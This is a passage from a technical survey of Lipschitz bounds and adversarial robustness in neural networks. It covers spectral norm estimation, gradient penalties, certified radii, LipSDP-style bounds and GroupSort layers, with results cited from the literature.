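The matrix W from the pruning example, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), has a spectral norm of 1.618. If v starts as (1, 0), then Wv = (1, 1), which scaled to unit length gives u = (0.707, 0.707). Multiplying u by Wᵀ gives (1.414, 0.707). The length of this vector, 1.581, is the first estimate of the spectral norm, and dividing the vector by it gives the new v, (0.894, 0.447). A second round gives an estimate of 1.617.

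Each round of power iteration multiplies the component of v along each singular direction by the square of that direction's singular value, so the direction with the largest singular value soon dominates unless the second largest is nearly equal. The estimate approaches the true norm from below. This underestimation matters little for a penalty but can invalidate a certificate.

The weights change only slightly between training steps, so the vectors from the last step are a good starting point for the next. Yoshida and Miyato found that one round per step was enough.

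### Convolutional layers

In a convolutional layer, the kernel (all the layer's filters together) is much smaller than the matrix it represents. *Fantastic Four* (2019) writes this matrix out in full, with n² rows per output channel and n² columns per input channel for an n×n image. With 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 32×32 image, the matrix is 65,536×65,536. Yoshida and Miyato, and later Miyato and colleagues, instead reshaped the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and applied power iteration to that. For a 3×3 kernel with the same channels, the reshaped matrix would be 64×576.

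The small matrix describes what the layer does to a single patch of the image. But patches overlap, so a change to one pixel affects several outputs. In one dimension, the kernel (1, 1, 1) replaces each value with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. As a 1×3 matrix, its norm is √3, or about 1.73. When applied to a long constant signal, however, the kernel triples every value away from the ends, so the layer's norm is close to 3.

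Cisse and colleagues bounded how far a convolution's true norm can exceed the norm of its reshaped kernel. In one dimension, a kernel of width 2k + 1 uses each input value at most 2k + 1 times, so the true norm is at most √(2k + 1) times the reshaped norm. By the same argument, the factor for a 3×3 image kernel is at most 3. Parseval networks divide the output by this factor, which is safe but often too strict. For example, a 3×3 layer that would otherwise copy its input shrinks it threefold, even though the reshaped norm was already correct.

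Miyato and colleagues noted that the norm depends on the layer's stride (how far the kernel moves at each step) and padding (how the layer fills in the image's edges), but they treated the discrepancy as a fixed constant. The discrepancy can be large in practice. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, applied the reshaping method to a small version of AlexNet with a target norm of 1.60. The reshaped kernels of its two convolutional layers met the target, but the layers' true norms were 7.72 and 7.45. The product of the two norms was therefore about 57.5 instead of 2.56.

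To fix this, they run power iteration on the layer itself, replacing Wv with the layer's convolution and Wᵀu with the transposed convolution, which most software already provides. This accounts for stride and padding without building the large matrix.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) showed how to compute all the singular values exactly when the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image. In that case, a Fourier transform splits the large matrix into n² small ones, one for each spatial frequency, whose singular values together are those of the layer. For the kernel (1, 1, 1), the largest singular value is 3 and comes from frequency zero, the constant signal. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) points out that many real layers do not wrap around, so for them these values are only approximate and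 need adjusting.

### Do layer-wise limits make networks robust?

Farnia and colleagues tested their version of spectral normalisation on 42 combinations of dataset, network and training method. This version scales a layer down only if the layer's norm exceeds a limit, which they chose using validation images. With ordinary training, the limit made AlexNet more robust to single-step and 15-step gradient attacks, but adversarial training helped more, and combining the two worked best. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for networks trained and tested with 15-step PGD.

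| Network and norm of the attack | Training images, no limit | Training images, with limit | Test images, no limit | Test images, with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ℓ2 | 99% | 92% | 50% | 62% |
| AlexNet, ℓ∞ | 99% | 86% | 44% | 54% |
| Inception, ℓ2 | 99% | 100% | 53% | 58% |
| Inception, ℓ∞ | 98% | 62% | 48% | 56% |
| ResNet, ℓ2 | 99% | 100% | 49% | 55% |
| ResNet, ℓ∞ | 98% | 72% | 44% | 53% |

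Accuracy on attacked test images rose by 5 to 12 percentage points, but accuracy on attacked training images fell in four of the six cases. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from reducing robust overfitting, as with weight decay. On MNIST, where the networks already resisted the same kind of attack well, the limit added at most one point.

These gains look larger than they are because the baselines used no weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation. In a separate comparison for AlexNet under the ℓ2 attack, validation accuracy was 48% with no regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation was thus five points better than weight decay, compared with twelve points better than no regularisation. Even the five-point advantage may be overstated, since Farnia and colleagues tuned the spectral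 limit but report only one strength of weight decay.

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, got a much worse result for layer-wise limits without adversarial training. They trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with Yoshida and Miyato's penalty and set its strength so that accuracy on unaltered images fell about as much as with adversarial training. That accuracy fell from 93.5% to 81.5%, but the network was hardly more robust to 10-step PGD than an ordinary one. Using ten rounds of power iteration per training step instead of one made no difference.

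Roth and colleagues used batch normalisation, which can cancel the effect of shrinking the weights, and Farnia and colleagues did not. This difference may explain part of the disagreement.

In *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), controlling each layer's spectral norm more accurately, by clipping it during training, improved accuracy on unaltered test images but made networks only slightly more robust to PGD and to the Carlini and Wagner attack. A variant that improved robustness much more lowered accuracy on unaltered images.

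None of these experiments used AutoAttack, so the reported gains may be too high. Layer-wise limits used as the only defence failed even against a 10-step attack in the experiment by Roth and colleagues, so the main objection to them does not depend on stronger attacks.

### Penalising the input gradient

Instead of limiting each layer, one can penalise the slope of the loss at the training images. The penalty follows from the worst-case loss that adversarial training tries to minimise. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input x. For a small perturbation δ,

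loss(x + δ) ≈ loss(x) + g·δ.

As with a linear classifier, the largest value of g·δ within a budget ε is ε times the dual norm, ε‖g‖\*. The worst-case loss is therefore approximately

loss(x) + ε‖g‖\*.

For an ℓ∞ attack, the penalty is ε times the sum of the absolute values of g, and the perturbation that reaches the maximum is the FGSM step.

The approximation ignores curvature. The next term in the expansion is ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it grows with the square of the perturbation. Suppose that along some direction the loss has a slope of 0.1 and a second derivative of 10. The slope accounts for two thirds of the rise in loss at a distance of 0.01, but only a sixth at a distance of 0.1. The penalty can therefore be small even when the loss is flat at the training images and steep a short distance away.

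Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proposed curvature penalties in 2018 to make first-order estimates of the loss more reliable. These penalise the squared difference between the loss gradients at an image x and a nearby point x + hz, ‖∇loss(x + hz) − ∇loss(x)‖². A small difference means that the loss is close to linear between the two points, as a first-order estimate assumes.

The gradient of the loss can also be small merely because the network is confident, which is how large logits cause gradient masking. For cross-entropy,

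g = Jᵀ(p − y),

where J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the input values, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Consider a two-class problem in which the output margin is 1 and changes by 1 per unit of distance. The gradient has size 0.27. Multiplying the logits by 10 reduces it to about 0.0005.

This happens in real networks. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet images. A 10-step PGD attack left 0.25% of the images correctly classified. The sum of the absolute gradient values averaged 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on the rest. AutoAttack, which is much less sensitive to this kind of masking, reduced accuracy to zero.

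Penalising the Jacobian itself removes this loophole, because scaling up the logits scales up J. The usual form penalises the squared Frobenius norm of J at each training image. Yoshida and Miyato thought this required too much computation. They also dismissed a less demanding version that penalises each layer's Jacobian separately, because without the activation functions it is weight decay. Roth and colleagues add that the Frobenius norm is a poor target here too, because an ℓ2 attacker mainly exploits the largest singular value of J.

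### The comparison on ImageNet

Early gradient penalties did worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues showed that the choice of activation function was a large part of the problem. They fine-tuned a pretrained Swin transformer on unaltered ImageNet photographs with the loss

0.8 · cross-entropy + 1.2 · (ε/0.225) · (sum of the absolute values of g),

where ε is 4/255 and 0.225 adjusts for the scaling of the pixel values. They compared it with a network that they had adversarially trained with three-step PGD at the same budget. The last three columns give accuracy under AutoAttack in ℓ∞.

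| Training method | Unaltered images | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The gradient penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training in about 63% of the computing time. It nearly matched adversarial training at the two smaller budgets, although a model adversarially trained with a smaller budget might have done better there. Under a 100-step PGD attack with budgets up to 32/255, the penalty never trailed adversarial training by more than ten percentage points. A slightly stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to about 76%.

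The Swin transformer uses a smooth activation function called GELU. To isolate its effect, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues replaced the ReLUs in a pretrained ResNet-50 with GELU or SiLU, another smooth function. They fine-tuned each version briefly and then trained it with either the gradient penalty or adversarial training.

| Activation | Gradient penalty, unaltered images | Gradient penalty, AutoAttack at 4/255 | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, AutoAttack at 4/255 |
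|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GELU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Switching from ReLU to GELU added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty but only one point with adversarial training. Reducing the penalty requires calculating how the input gradient changes as the weights change. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at its threshold and is constant on either side, so the computed derivative of the penalty misses the effect of inputs crossing a threshold, which is where much of the change in slope happens. The slope of a smooth activation such as GELU changes gradually, so the derivative includes this effect.

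The comparison used the same penalty strength for all three activations, and a ReLU network might do better with a weaker penalty. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also found that training collapsed, even in smooth networks, when they used a non-adaptive optimiser or set the initial learning rate too high.

Other penalties act on the gradient's direction or on related quantities. In the same paper, a penalty that aligned the gradients of the class scores with the edges in the image, without limiting their size, gave the Swin transformer a robust accuracy of 35.02%. *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (2024) reports that another smoothing penalty beats the input-gradient penalty on a ResNet-18 under both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. However, ResNets normally use ReLUs, so the comparison may have tested the gradient penalty where it performs worst.

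### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Roth and colleagues proved that a form of adversarial training is itself a penalty on the network's local slope. In their version, the attacker looks for the perturbation that changes the list of logits the most, and training minimises

loss(x) + λ · [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖ ].

If the whole ball of allowed perturbations around an input x lies inside one of a ReLU network's linear regions, a perturbation δ changes the logits by Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. With ℓ2 norms for both input and output, the largest possible length of this change is εσ(J), where ε is the radius of the ball and σ(J) is the spectral norm of J. Training then penalises this quantity with weight λ by minimising loss(x) + λεσ(J). For other pairs of norms, the corresponding operator norm replaces the spectral norm.

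The attack also finds this maximum in the same way as power iteration. Each PGD step runs the perturbed input forward to get the change in the logits, Jδ, then backpropagates that change, which multiplies it by Jᵀ. If the step size is very large, projection back onto the ball rescales the result to length ε. If J is the 2×2 matrix from the power-iteration example and ε is 0.1, one PGD step from (0.1, 0) leads to (0.0894, 0.0447), as before. This perturbation changes the logits by 0.161, and the largest change possible with a perturbation of this length is 0.162.

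The theorem requires a budget small enough to stay inside one linear region, a step size that goes to infinity, and an attacker's loss that compares logits, whereas standard adversarial training uses cross-entropy. Because these conditions are strict, Roth and colleagues tested whether the equivalence holds approximately in practice. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training and with an explicit penalty on the Jacobian's spectral norm. At similar accuracy on unaltered images (83.6% and 84.6% for the seven-layer network), the two methods produced about equal robustness to 10-step PGD. Both strongly reduced the singular values of the Jacobian at test images, while the layer-wise penalty barely changed them. Successful perturbations pointed mostly along the directions with the largest singular values.

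The explicit penalty takes as much compute as adversarial training, but it is useful for explaining why adversarial training works. The two methods produce equally robust models, at least against PGD, which is good evidence for the explanation.

Roth and colleagues also concluded that gradient penalties cannot protect well against iterative attacks, because a gradient corresponds to a single backward pass, which is usually a poor estimate of the Jacobian's leading singular direction. The ImageNet results count against this conclusion. An attacker needs only a change in the logits that makes a wrong class win, which need not be the largest possible change. A perturbation that raises all the logits equally can change them a great deal without affecting the prediction, and such changes don't contribute to the gradient of the loss. With smooth activations, a single backward pass seems to capture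 most of the sensitivity that an attacker can exploit.

### Local and uniform control

Layer-wise limits are a poor proxy for the slope near the data. Suppose one layer multiplies two coordinates by 3 and 1/3, and the next multiplies them by 1/3 and 3. Each layer has a spectral norm of 3, so the product bound is 9, but together the layers leave every input unchanged, so their true norm is 1. Spectral normalisation divides both layers by 3, which shrinks the output margin ninefold but leaves the input margin unchanged.

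The smaller output margin makes the training data harder to fit. The 1-Lipschitz network from the first section had an output margin of about 0.34 at its test image. With ten classes, the softmax could give the correct class a probability as low as 13.5%, even though the prediction is right and comparatively robust. Cross-entropy training keeps pushing the logits to grow, but the Lipschitz limit prevents it.

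A uniform limit also applies in regions without data, where a robust classifier may need steep transitions between classes. Adversarial training and the explicit Jacobian penalty allow such transitions because they act only near the training images. Roth and colleagues found that both methods made the network's linear regions larger around test images but had no effect around random points far from the data.

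A bound on the global Lipschitz constant holds for new images as well as training images, which is why Yoshida and Miyato limited the layers' spectral norms rather than training on adversarial examples. A gradient penalty at the training images does not guarantee a low slope at new ones, and robust overfitting shows that the benefit can fail to carry over. A low slope at an image also does not certify robustness there, since the network may be steeper elsewhere in the ball around it.

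## Calculating a network's Lipschitz constant

A penalty on a network's slope can work with a rough estimate of that slope, but a certificate needs an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, ideally a tight one. The certified radius is the output margin divided by √2 · L, so an estimate of L that is too low gives a false certificate, while one that is too high only shortens the radius.

The network's slope at a single input is easy to calculate as the spectral norm of the Jacobian. The global Lipschitz constant is the largest value this norm takes at any input, so checking more inputs can only improve a lower bound on it.

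### Why exact calculation is hard

Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that calculating the constant exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The difficulty is that each ReLU can be on or off. If a network's output is the sum of its hidden neurons, its gradient at an input is the sum of the weight vectors of the neurons that are on there. If the weight vectors are also linearly independent, every combination of on and off occurs at some input, so the Lipschitz constant is the length of the longest vector that can be made by adding some of them together. With 100 neurons there are about 10³⁰ combinations, and finding the one that gives the longest vector is a known NP-hard problem.

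A search over a fine grid works well for a network with two or three inputs. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes LipMIP, a method that is exact for ReLU networks on a bounded region but needs considerably more computation than most approximate methods.

### Where the product bound loses accuracy

The chain rule gives the Jacobian of a ReLU network with K weight layers as

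J(x) = W_K · D_(K−1) · W_(K−1) · … · D₁ · W₁,

where each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron that is on at x and a 0 for every neuron that is off. Multiplying by D never lengthens a vector, so the norm of J(x) is at most the product of the layers' spectral norms. This is the bound that Szegedy and colleagues calculated for AlexNet.

The network reaches the product bound only if each layer's most-stretched output, after the ReLUs zero the inactive neurons, points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. Let u be the unit vector along that output before the ReLUs, and v the unit vector along the direction the next layer stretches most. The fraction of the stretch that carries over is |Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢ|, where σᵢ is 1 if neuron i is on and 0 if it is off. In the worst case, only the neurons with a positive uᵢvᵢ are on. Scaman and Virmaux show that for random directions in a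 wide layer, this worst-case fraction approaches 1/π, or about 0.32. If each layer had only one large singular value, the product would therefore be too high by a factor of about π for each hidden layer, which multiplies to about 97 for a network with five weight layers.

Real layers have several large singular values, and training makes neighbouring layers depend on each other, so the product bound's actual slack varies. Scaman and Virmaux measured it on small networks with two inputs and 20 neurons per layer, for which a grid search finds nearly the true constant. With four layers, the product bound was 33 and the grid search gave 6.6. With ten layers, the product bound was 19,248, the grid search gave 17.1, and the product of the Frobenius norms was 7.3 million.

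Theory also suggests that the slack in the product bound grows quickly with depth. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks with random weights, as they are before training. For sufficiently wide networks without biases, the true ℓ2 constant grows with the number of hidden layers H only like √(1 + ln H), up to a constant factor. Each hidden weight matrix has a spectral norm of about 2.8, so going from 10 to 20 hidden layers multiplies the product bound by about 33,000, while √(1 + ln H) rises by only 10%. Training changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't directly cover trained networks.

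### A function that the product bound overstates

Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, showed that for some functions no choice of weights makes the product bound tight. Their example is the absolute value |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In the ℓ∞ norm, the norm of a weight matrix is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. The first layer has the rows (1) and (−1), so its norm is 1. The second layer has the single row (1, 1), so its norm is 2, and the product bound is 2. The bound allows for a change that raises both neurons' inputs at once, but any change in x that raises one lowers the other.

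Every other ReLU network that computes |x| also has a product bound of at least 2. To prove this, Huster and colleagues follow a network's output along a straight line on which no input coordinate changes by more than 1 per unit. They add up the changes in the output's slope along the line, plus the absolute slope at each far end. If the product bound is k, this total is at most 2k. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has an absolute value of 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and k must be at least 2.

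The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Each input coordinate has a constant slope of at most 1 along the line, so its total is at most 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A weight layer can multiply the largest total by no more than its ℓ∞ norm, and a ReLU can't increase the total. For example, a straight line with slope 3 has a total of 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. After a ReLU, its slope jumps from 0 to 3, so the total is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6 again.

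The gap widens for functions with more turns. A zigzag of m straight pieces, with slopes alternating between s and −s, has a total of 2ms, so its product bound is at least ms, while its true constant is s. If m is 10, the certified radius is at most a tenth of the radius that the true constant would give.

A developer who penalises the product bound during training also penalises turns. The network can lower the penalty by making its slopes shallower, but this shrinks its output margins, even if a function with many turns and a small true constant would fit the data well. Huster and colleagues used such a penalty to train a network with 500 hidden neurons on MNIST. Certified robustness improved at first, but as the penalty grew stronger, ordinary accuracy fell and certified robustness eventually stopped improving. The same happened on the training images, which suggests that the networks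 were too restricted rather than overfitted. Adding layers helped only a little.

An earlier method gave better certificates by bounding two layers together. It searches for the combination of active neurons with the steepest slope. For |x|, the possible slopes are 0, 1 and −1, so this bound is exact. For other networks it can still be loose, because it includes combinations that no input produces. Another remedy is to replace the ReLU with an activation function that sorts its inputs, as many networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant do.

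### Semidefinite programs

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, bounded all the layers together with a method called LipSDP. Suppose the network's input changes by Δx, which changes the input of neuron j by aⱼ and its output by bⱼ. A ReLU's output changes in the same direction as its input and by no more, so bⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ) is never negative. LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λⱼ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ for which

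ρ‖Δx‖² − ‖ΔF‖² ≥ 2 · Σ λⱼbⱼ(aⱼ − bⱼ)

holds for all possible values of Δx and the bⱼ, where ΔF is the resulting change in the logits. In the real network the right side is never negative, so ‖ΔF‖ is at most √ρ · ‖Δx‖, and √ρ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. Finding the best ρ and multipliers is a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software can solve.

For |x|, a₁ = Δx, a₂ = −Δx and ΔF = b₁ + b₂. If ρ and both multipliers are 1, the left side minus the right side is (Δx − b₁ + b₂)², which cannot be negative. LipSDP therefore proves an upper bound of 1, which equals the true Lipschitz constant.

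LipSDP does worse on another way of writing a simple function, x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). It constrains each neuron separately, so it allows both to be fully on at once and gives a bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. This example also casts doubt on a check in the 2019 paper. Fazlyab and colleagues concluded that their bounds for MNIST networks were almost exact because they were close to the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, which they took to be a lower bound on the true constant. That norm is also 2 in this example, so it is not a lower bound for ReLU networks in general.

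The main drawback of LipSDP is its running time, which for a single hidden layer rose from 5 seconds with 500 neurons to 12 minutes with 3,000. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, split the large problem into a sequence of smaller ones, one per layer. For n hidden layers of m neurons, they put the computational complexity of LipSDP at the order of n⁴m⁴ and that of ECLipsE at nm⁴. A simplified version, ECLipsE-Fast, replaces each small problem with a formula and reduces the complexity to nm³. Xu and Sivaranjani compared the methods on a random network with 20 layers of 80 neurons.

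| Method | Bound as a share of the product bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| LipSDP, one multiplier per neuron | 76.5% | 303 seconds |
| ECLipsE | 76.5% | 28 seconds |
| LipSDP, one multiplier per layer | 87.8% | 125 seconds |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 88.1% | 0.05 seconds |

For networks with 100 layers, LipSDP did not finish within 15 minutes. ECLipsE computed a bound that was 56% of the product bound in 157 seconds, and ECLipsE-Fast computed one that was 75% of it in 0.14 seconds.

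The gains depend heavily on the network. In 2025, Xu and Sivaranjani tested other random networks, including one with 30 layers of 60 neurons and a product bound of 50,682. ECLipsE-Fast lowered this to 40, ECLipsE to 3.2 and LipSDP to 1.3. Across the 20 large networks tested that year, ECLipsE's bounds were 1.6 to 5.2 times higher than LipSDP's, even though LipSDP had to split each network into separate blocks of ten layers to finish in time. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes ECLipsE as nearly as tight as LipSDP, which matches the 2024 results but not those from 2025.

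### A cheaper bound for image classifiers

These experiments used fully connected networks with at most 3,000 neurons per layer. A convolutional layer for small photographs can correspond to a matrix with tens of thousands of rows, which is too large for a semidefinite program. Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*, developed a less accurate but much cheaper method called LipLT. It uses the fact that

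ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2.

The first term is linear, and the second has a slope of at most ½ in absolute value. For a network with one hidden layer, bounding the two parts separately gives

L ≤ ½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖.

This bound is never worse than the product bound, because ‖W₂W₁‖ is at most ‖W₂‖ · ‖W₁‖. For |x|, W₂W₁ is 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. In deeper networks, LipLT applies the same split at every layer. At best, it halves the product bound once per hidden layer, and the number of matrix norms it needs grows with the square of the depth.

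Fazlyab and colleagues also bounded the slope of each difference between two logits directly, instead of using √2 · L for every pair of classes. For an MNIST network that they had trained with LipLT, the product bound gave √2 · L = 2,760. Bounding each pair directly gave an average of 266 with the product bound and 64 with LipLT. Going from the first of these bounds to the last makes the certified radii roughly 43 times as large for the same network. The comparison probably favours LipLT, because the network was trained with it.

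### Bounds around a single input

A local bound can be much tighter because most neurons do not switch on or off within a small ball. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) calculates the range of inputs each neuron can receive when the network's input stays inside a given ball. If a ReLU cannot switch within that range, its slope is fixed at either 0 or 1, so the bound does not have to allow for both.

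In a random five-layer network with a product bound of 67, their most accurate version gave 12.2 for a ball of radius 5, 1.6 for a radius of 0.2 and 0.235 for a radius of 0.0016. The slope at the centre of the ball, which is a lower bound on the local constant, was also 0.235, so the last estimate is almost exact.

But the certified radius cannot exceed the radius of the ball, as with Hein and Andriushchenko's local guarantee. The table shows this for one MNIST image with an output margin of about 0.97, in a network trained with a Jacobian penalty.

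| Radius of the ball | Bound on the local constant | Output margin / (√2 · L) | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0 | 0.0115 | 0.0115 |
| 0.031 | 47.5 | 0.0145 | 0.0145 |
| 0.016 | 34.9 | 0.0197 | 0.0156 |
| 0.008 | 14.3 | 0.0481 | 0.0078 |

Choosing the best ball for each of 20 images gave an average certified radius of 0.0122, about six times the 0.0020 from the product bound. The network misclassified only 4.25% of the test images under a PGD attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, some 40 times the larger average radius. PGD may have missed some adversarial examples, but the gap is so large that the certificates almost certainly understate the network's robustness.

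Local information also helped little at the perturbation sizes that matter. For a ball of radius 0.5, the bound was 59.96 for all 20 images, so it no longer depended on the image.

### Estimates from below

Sampling slopes takes much less computation than proving a bound, and it works for networks of any size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced a robustness score called CLEVER. The method samples random points in a ball around an input and calculates the gradient of the difference between two logits at each point. The largest gradient in the sample is probably smaller than the largest in the ball, so the method fits an extreme value distribution to the sampled maxima to estimate the largest gradient in the ball. The score is the output margin divided by this estimate, and is meant to approximate a safe radius.

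Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking makes the problem worse. Suppose a network rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. Its gradient is zero almost everywhere, so the gradients CLEVER samples at random are almost certain to be zero, and the score becomes enormous. But a tiny change that pushes pixels across a rounding threshold can change the prediction. Gradient masking therefore misleads CLEVER as well as gradient-based attacks, even though CLEVER was supposed to be independent of attacks.

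In *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), Weng, Zhang and colleagues responded by replacing the gradient of such a step with a usable approximation. This deals with masking by steps the evaluator knows about, but Goodfellow's basic objection still holds, because a sample can always miss a small steep region. Like surviving an attack, a high CLEVER score is evidence of robustness, but it cannot replace a certificate.

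Even methods designed to give upper bounds can lose that guarantee when they use heuristics. SeqLip, Scaman and Virmaux's refinement of the product bound, lowered the estimate for a copy of AlexNet from 36 million to 5.5 million. But for large networks it uses a greedy search for the worst combination of active neurons, and Fazlyab and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that this search can underestimate the true constant.

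### Tighter bounds after ordinary training

Calculating L more accurately does not make a network more robust. The ResNet-56 in the first section changed its prediction for an image within a distance of 0.07, so no valid certified radius for that image can exceed 0.07.

Ordinary networks also tend to get useless certificates even when some of their predictions survive attack. In a 2023 comparison by Fazlyab and colleagues, an ordinary MNIST network classified 99.0% of unaltered images correctly and 45.4% under PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.58, but its certified accuracy at that radius was 0.0%. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network classified 32.5% correctly under PGD with a much smaller budget of 36/255 (about 0.14), and its certified accuracy was also 0.0%.

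Tighter bounds are most useful during training, when the network can still adapt to them. When LipLT was built into the training loss, the same MNIST architecture reached a certified accuracy of 63.4% at a radius of 1.58, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 96.3%.

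## Networks built to have a fixed Lipschitz constant

A developer can fix a network's Lipschitz constant before training instead of estimating it afterwards. If no layer can enlarge a change in its input, neither can the whole network, so L is at most 1 regardless of the learned weights. A bound of 1 is no more restrictive than any other positive bound, because multiplying the logits by any positive constant leaves the certified radii unchanged.

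It is easy to guarantee L ≤ 1 by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but harder to keep the network from being much flatter than the limit allows. Suppose there are two classes and a single score F, with the decision boundary at F = 0. If F is 1-Lipschitz, then |F(x)| is a certified radius, and it never exceeds the distance from x to the boundary. Brau and colleagues point out that this distance has a slope of exactly 1 almost everywhere, so F must be equally steep for its certified radii to be exact. A network with the same boundary and half the slope has certified radii half as large.

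### Orthogonal layers

A square matrix Q is orthogonal if QᵀQ = I. All its singular values are 1, so it preserves the length of every vector, as rotations and reflections do. Orthogonal layers scale all directions equally, so they avoid the mismatch between layers that makes the product bound loose. The product of several orthogonal layers is also orthogonal.

Limiting only the largest singular value does not have this effect. The two layers in the earlier example each had a spectral norm of 3 but together left every input unchanged. Dividing both layers' weights by 3 gives a product bound of 1 but a true slope of only 1/9.

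Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, studied networks whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1. They proved that if such a network has a slope of 1 almost everywhere, one can replace each weight matrix by an orthogonal one, whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. They enforced orthogonality with the same algorithm as Parseval networks, which stop it early. They ran two or three rounds of it at each training step and at least 15 at the end.

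### Why ReLU loses slope

The activation functions between the layers can still shrink the gradient. When a ReLU is off, its derivative is zero, so a small change in its input doesn't affect its output. If the ReLUs in each layer remove half of the gradient's squared length, ten layers shorten the gradient by a factor of 32.

Anil and colleagues proved that this loss is unavoidable in a plain stack of layers. If the weight matrices have spectral norms of at most 1, and the activation function acts on each neuron separately, never decreases and is 1-Lipschitz, the network can have a slope of 1 almost everywhere only if it is linear. The absolute value is again the simplest example of a function that such a network cannot represent. Writing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two layers with spectral norms of √2 each, and scaling both norms down to 1 gives |x|/2.

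In practice, ReLU networks become more linear when their Lipschitz constant is limited. Anil and colleagues trained MNIST networks with a limit of L = 10, and the ReLU version reached a slope of only about 8 on the training data. In the worst case, about a tenth of its neurons were active for every input and so acted linearly.

Their remedy was an activation function called GroupSort, which splits a layer's neurons into groups and sorts the values in each group. With groups of two it is called MaxMin or MinMax, and it turns (3, 5) into (5, 3). Sorting only reorders the values, so it preserves the gradient's norm. A network with MaxMin can compute |x| exactly using two layers that each have a spectral norm of 1. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts these into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2.

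The difference grows with the number of inputs. Anil and colleagues trained networks on a task whose best solution is a cone with a slope of 1, where a perfect solution scores 1. With three layers and 128 inputs, ReLU scored 0.51, MaxMin 0.87 and sorting the whole layer 1.00. With 512 inputs, the scores were 0.46, 0.72 and 1.00. But sorting the whole layer is often harder to train, and later classifiers mostly sort pairs.

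Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output arbitrarily closely on a closed and bounded region. Sorting the outputs of two networks gives their maximum and minimum. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions that is closed under these two operations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function, provided that, for any two points and any values at them that the Lipschitz condition allows, some member takes those values. The proof limits the ℓ∞ norms of the later weight matrices instead of their spectral norms, because placing two networks side by side leaves the sum of absolute values in each row unchanged but can push a spectral norm above 1. They left open whether the theorem also holds for spectral norms, which ℓ2 certificates normally use.

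### ReLU with a skip connection

The theorem against ReLU covers plain stacks only. A residual layer adds its input back to its output, and one form of it is 1-Lipschitz even with ReLUs:

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖²,

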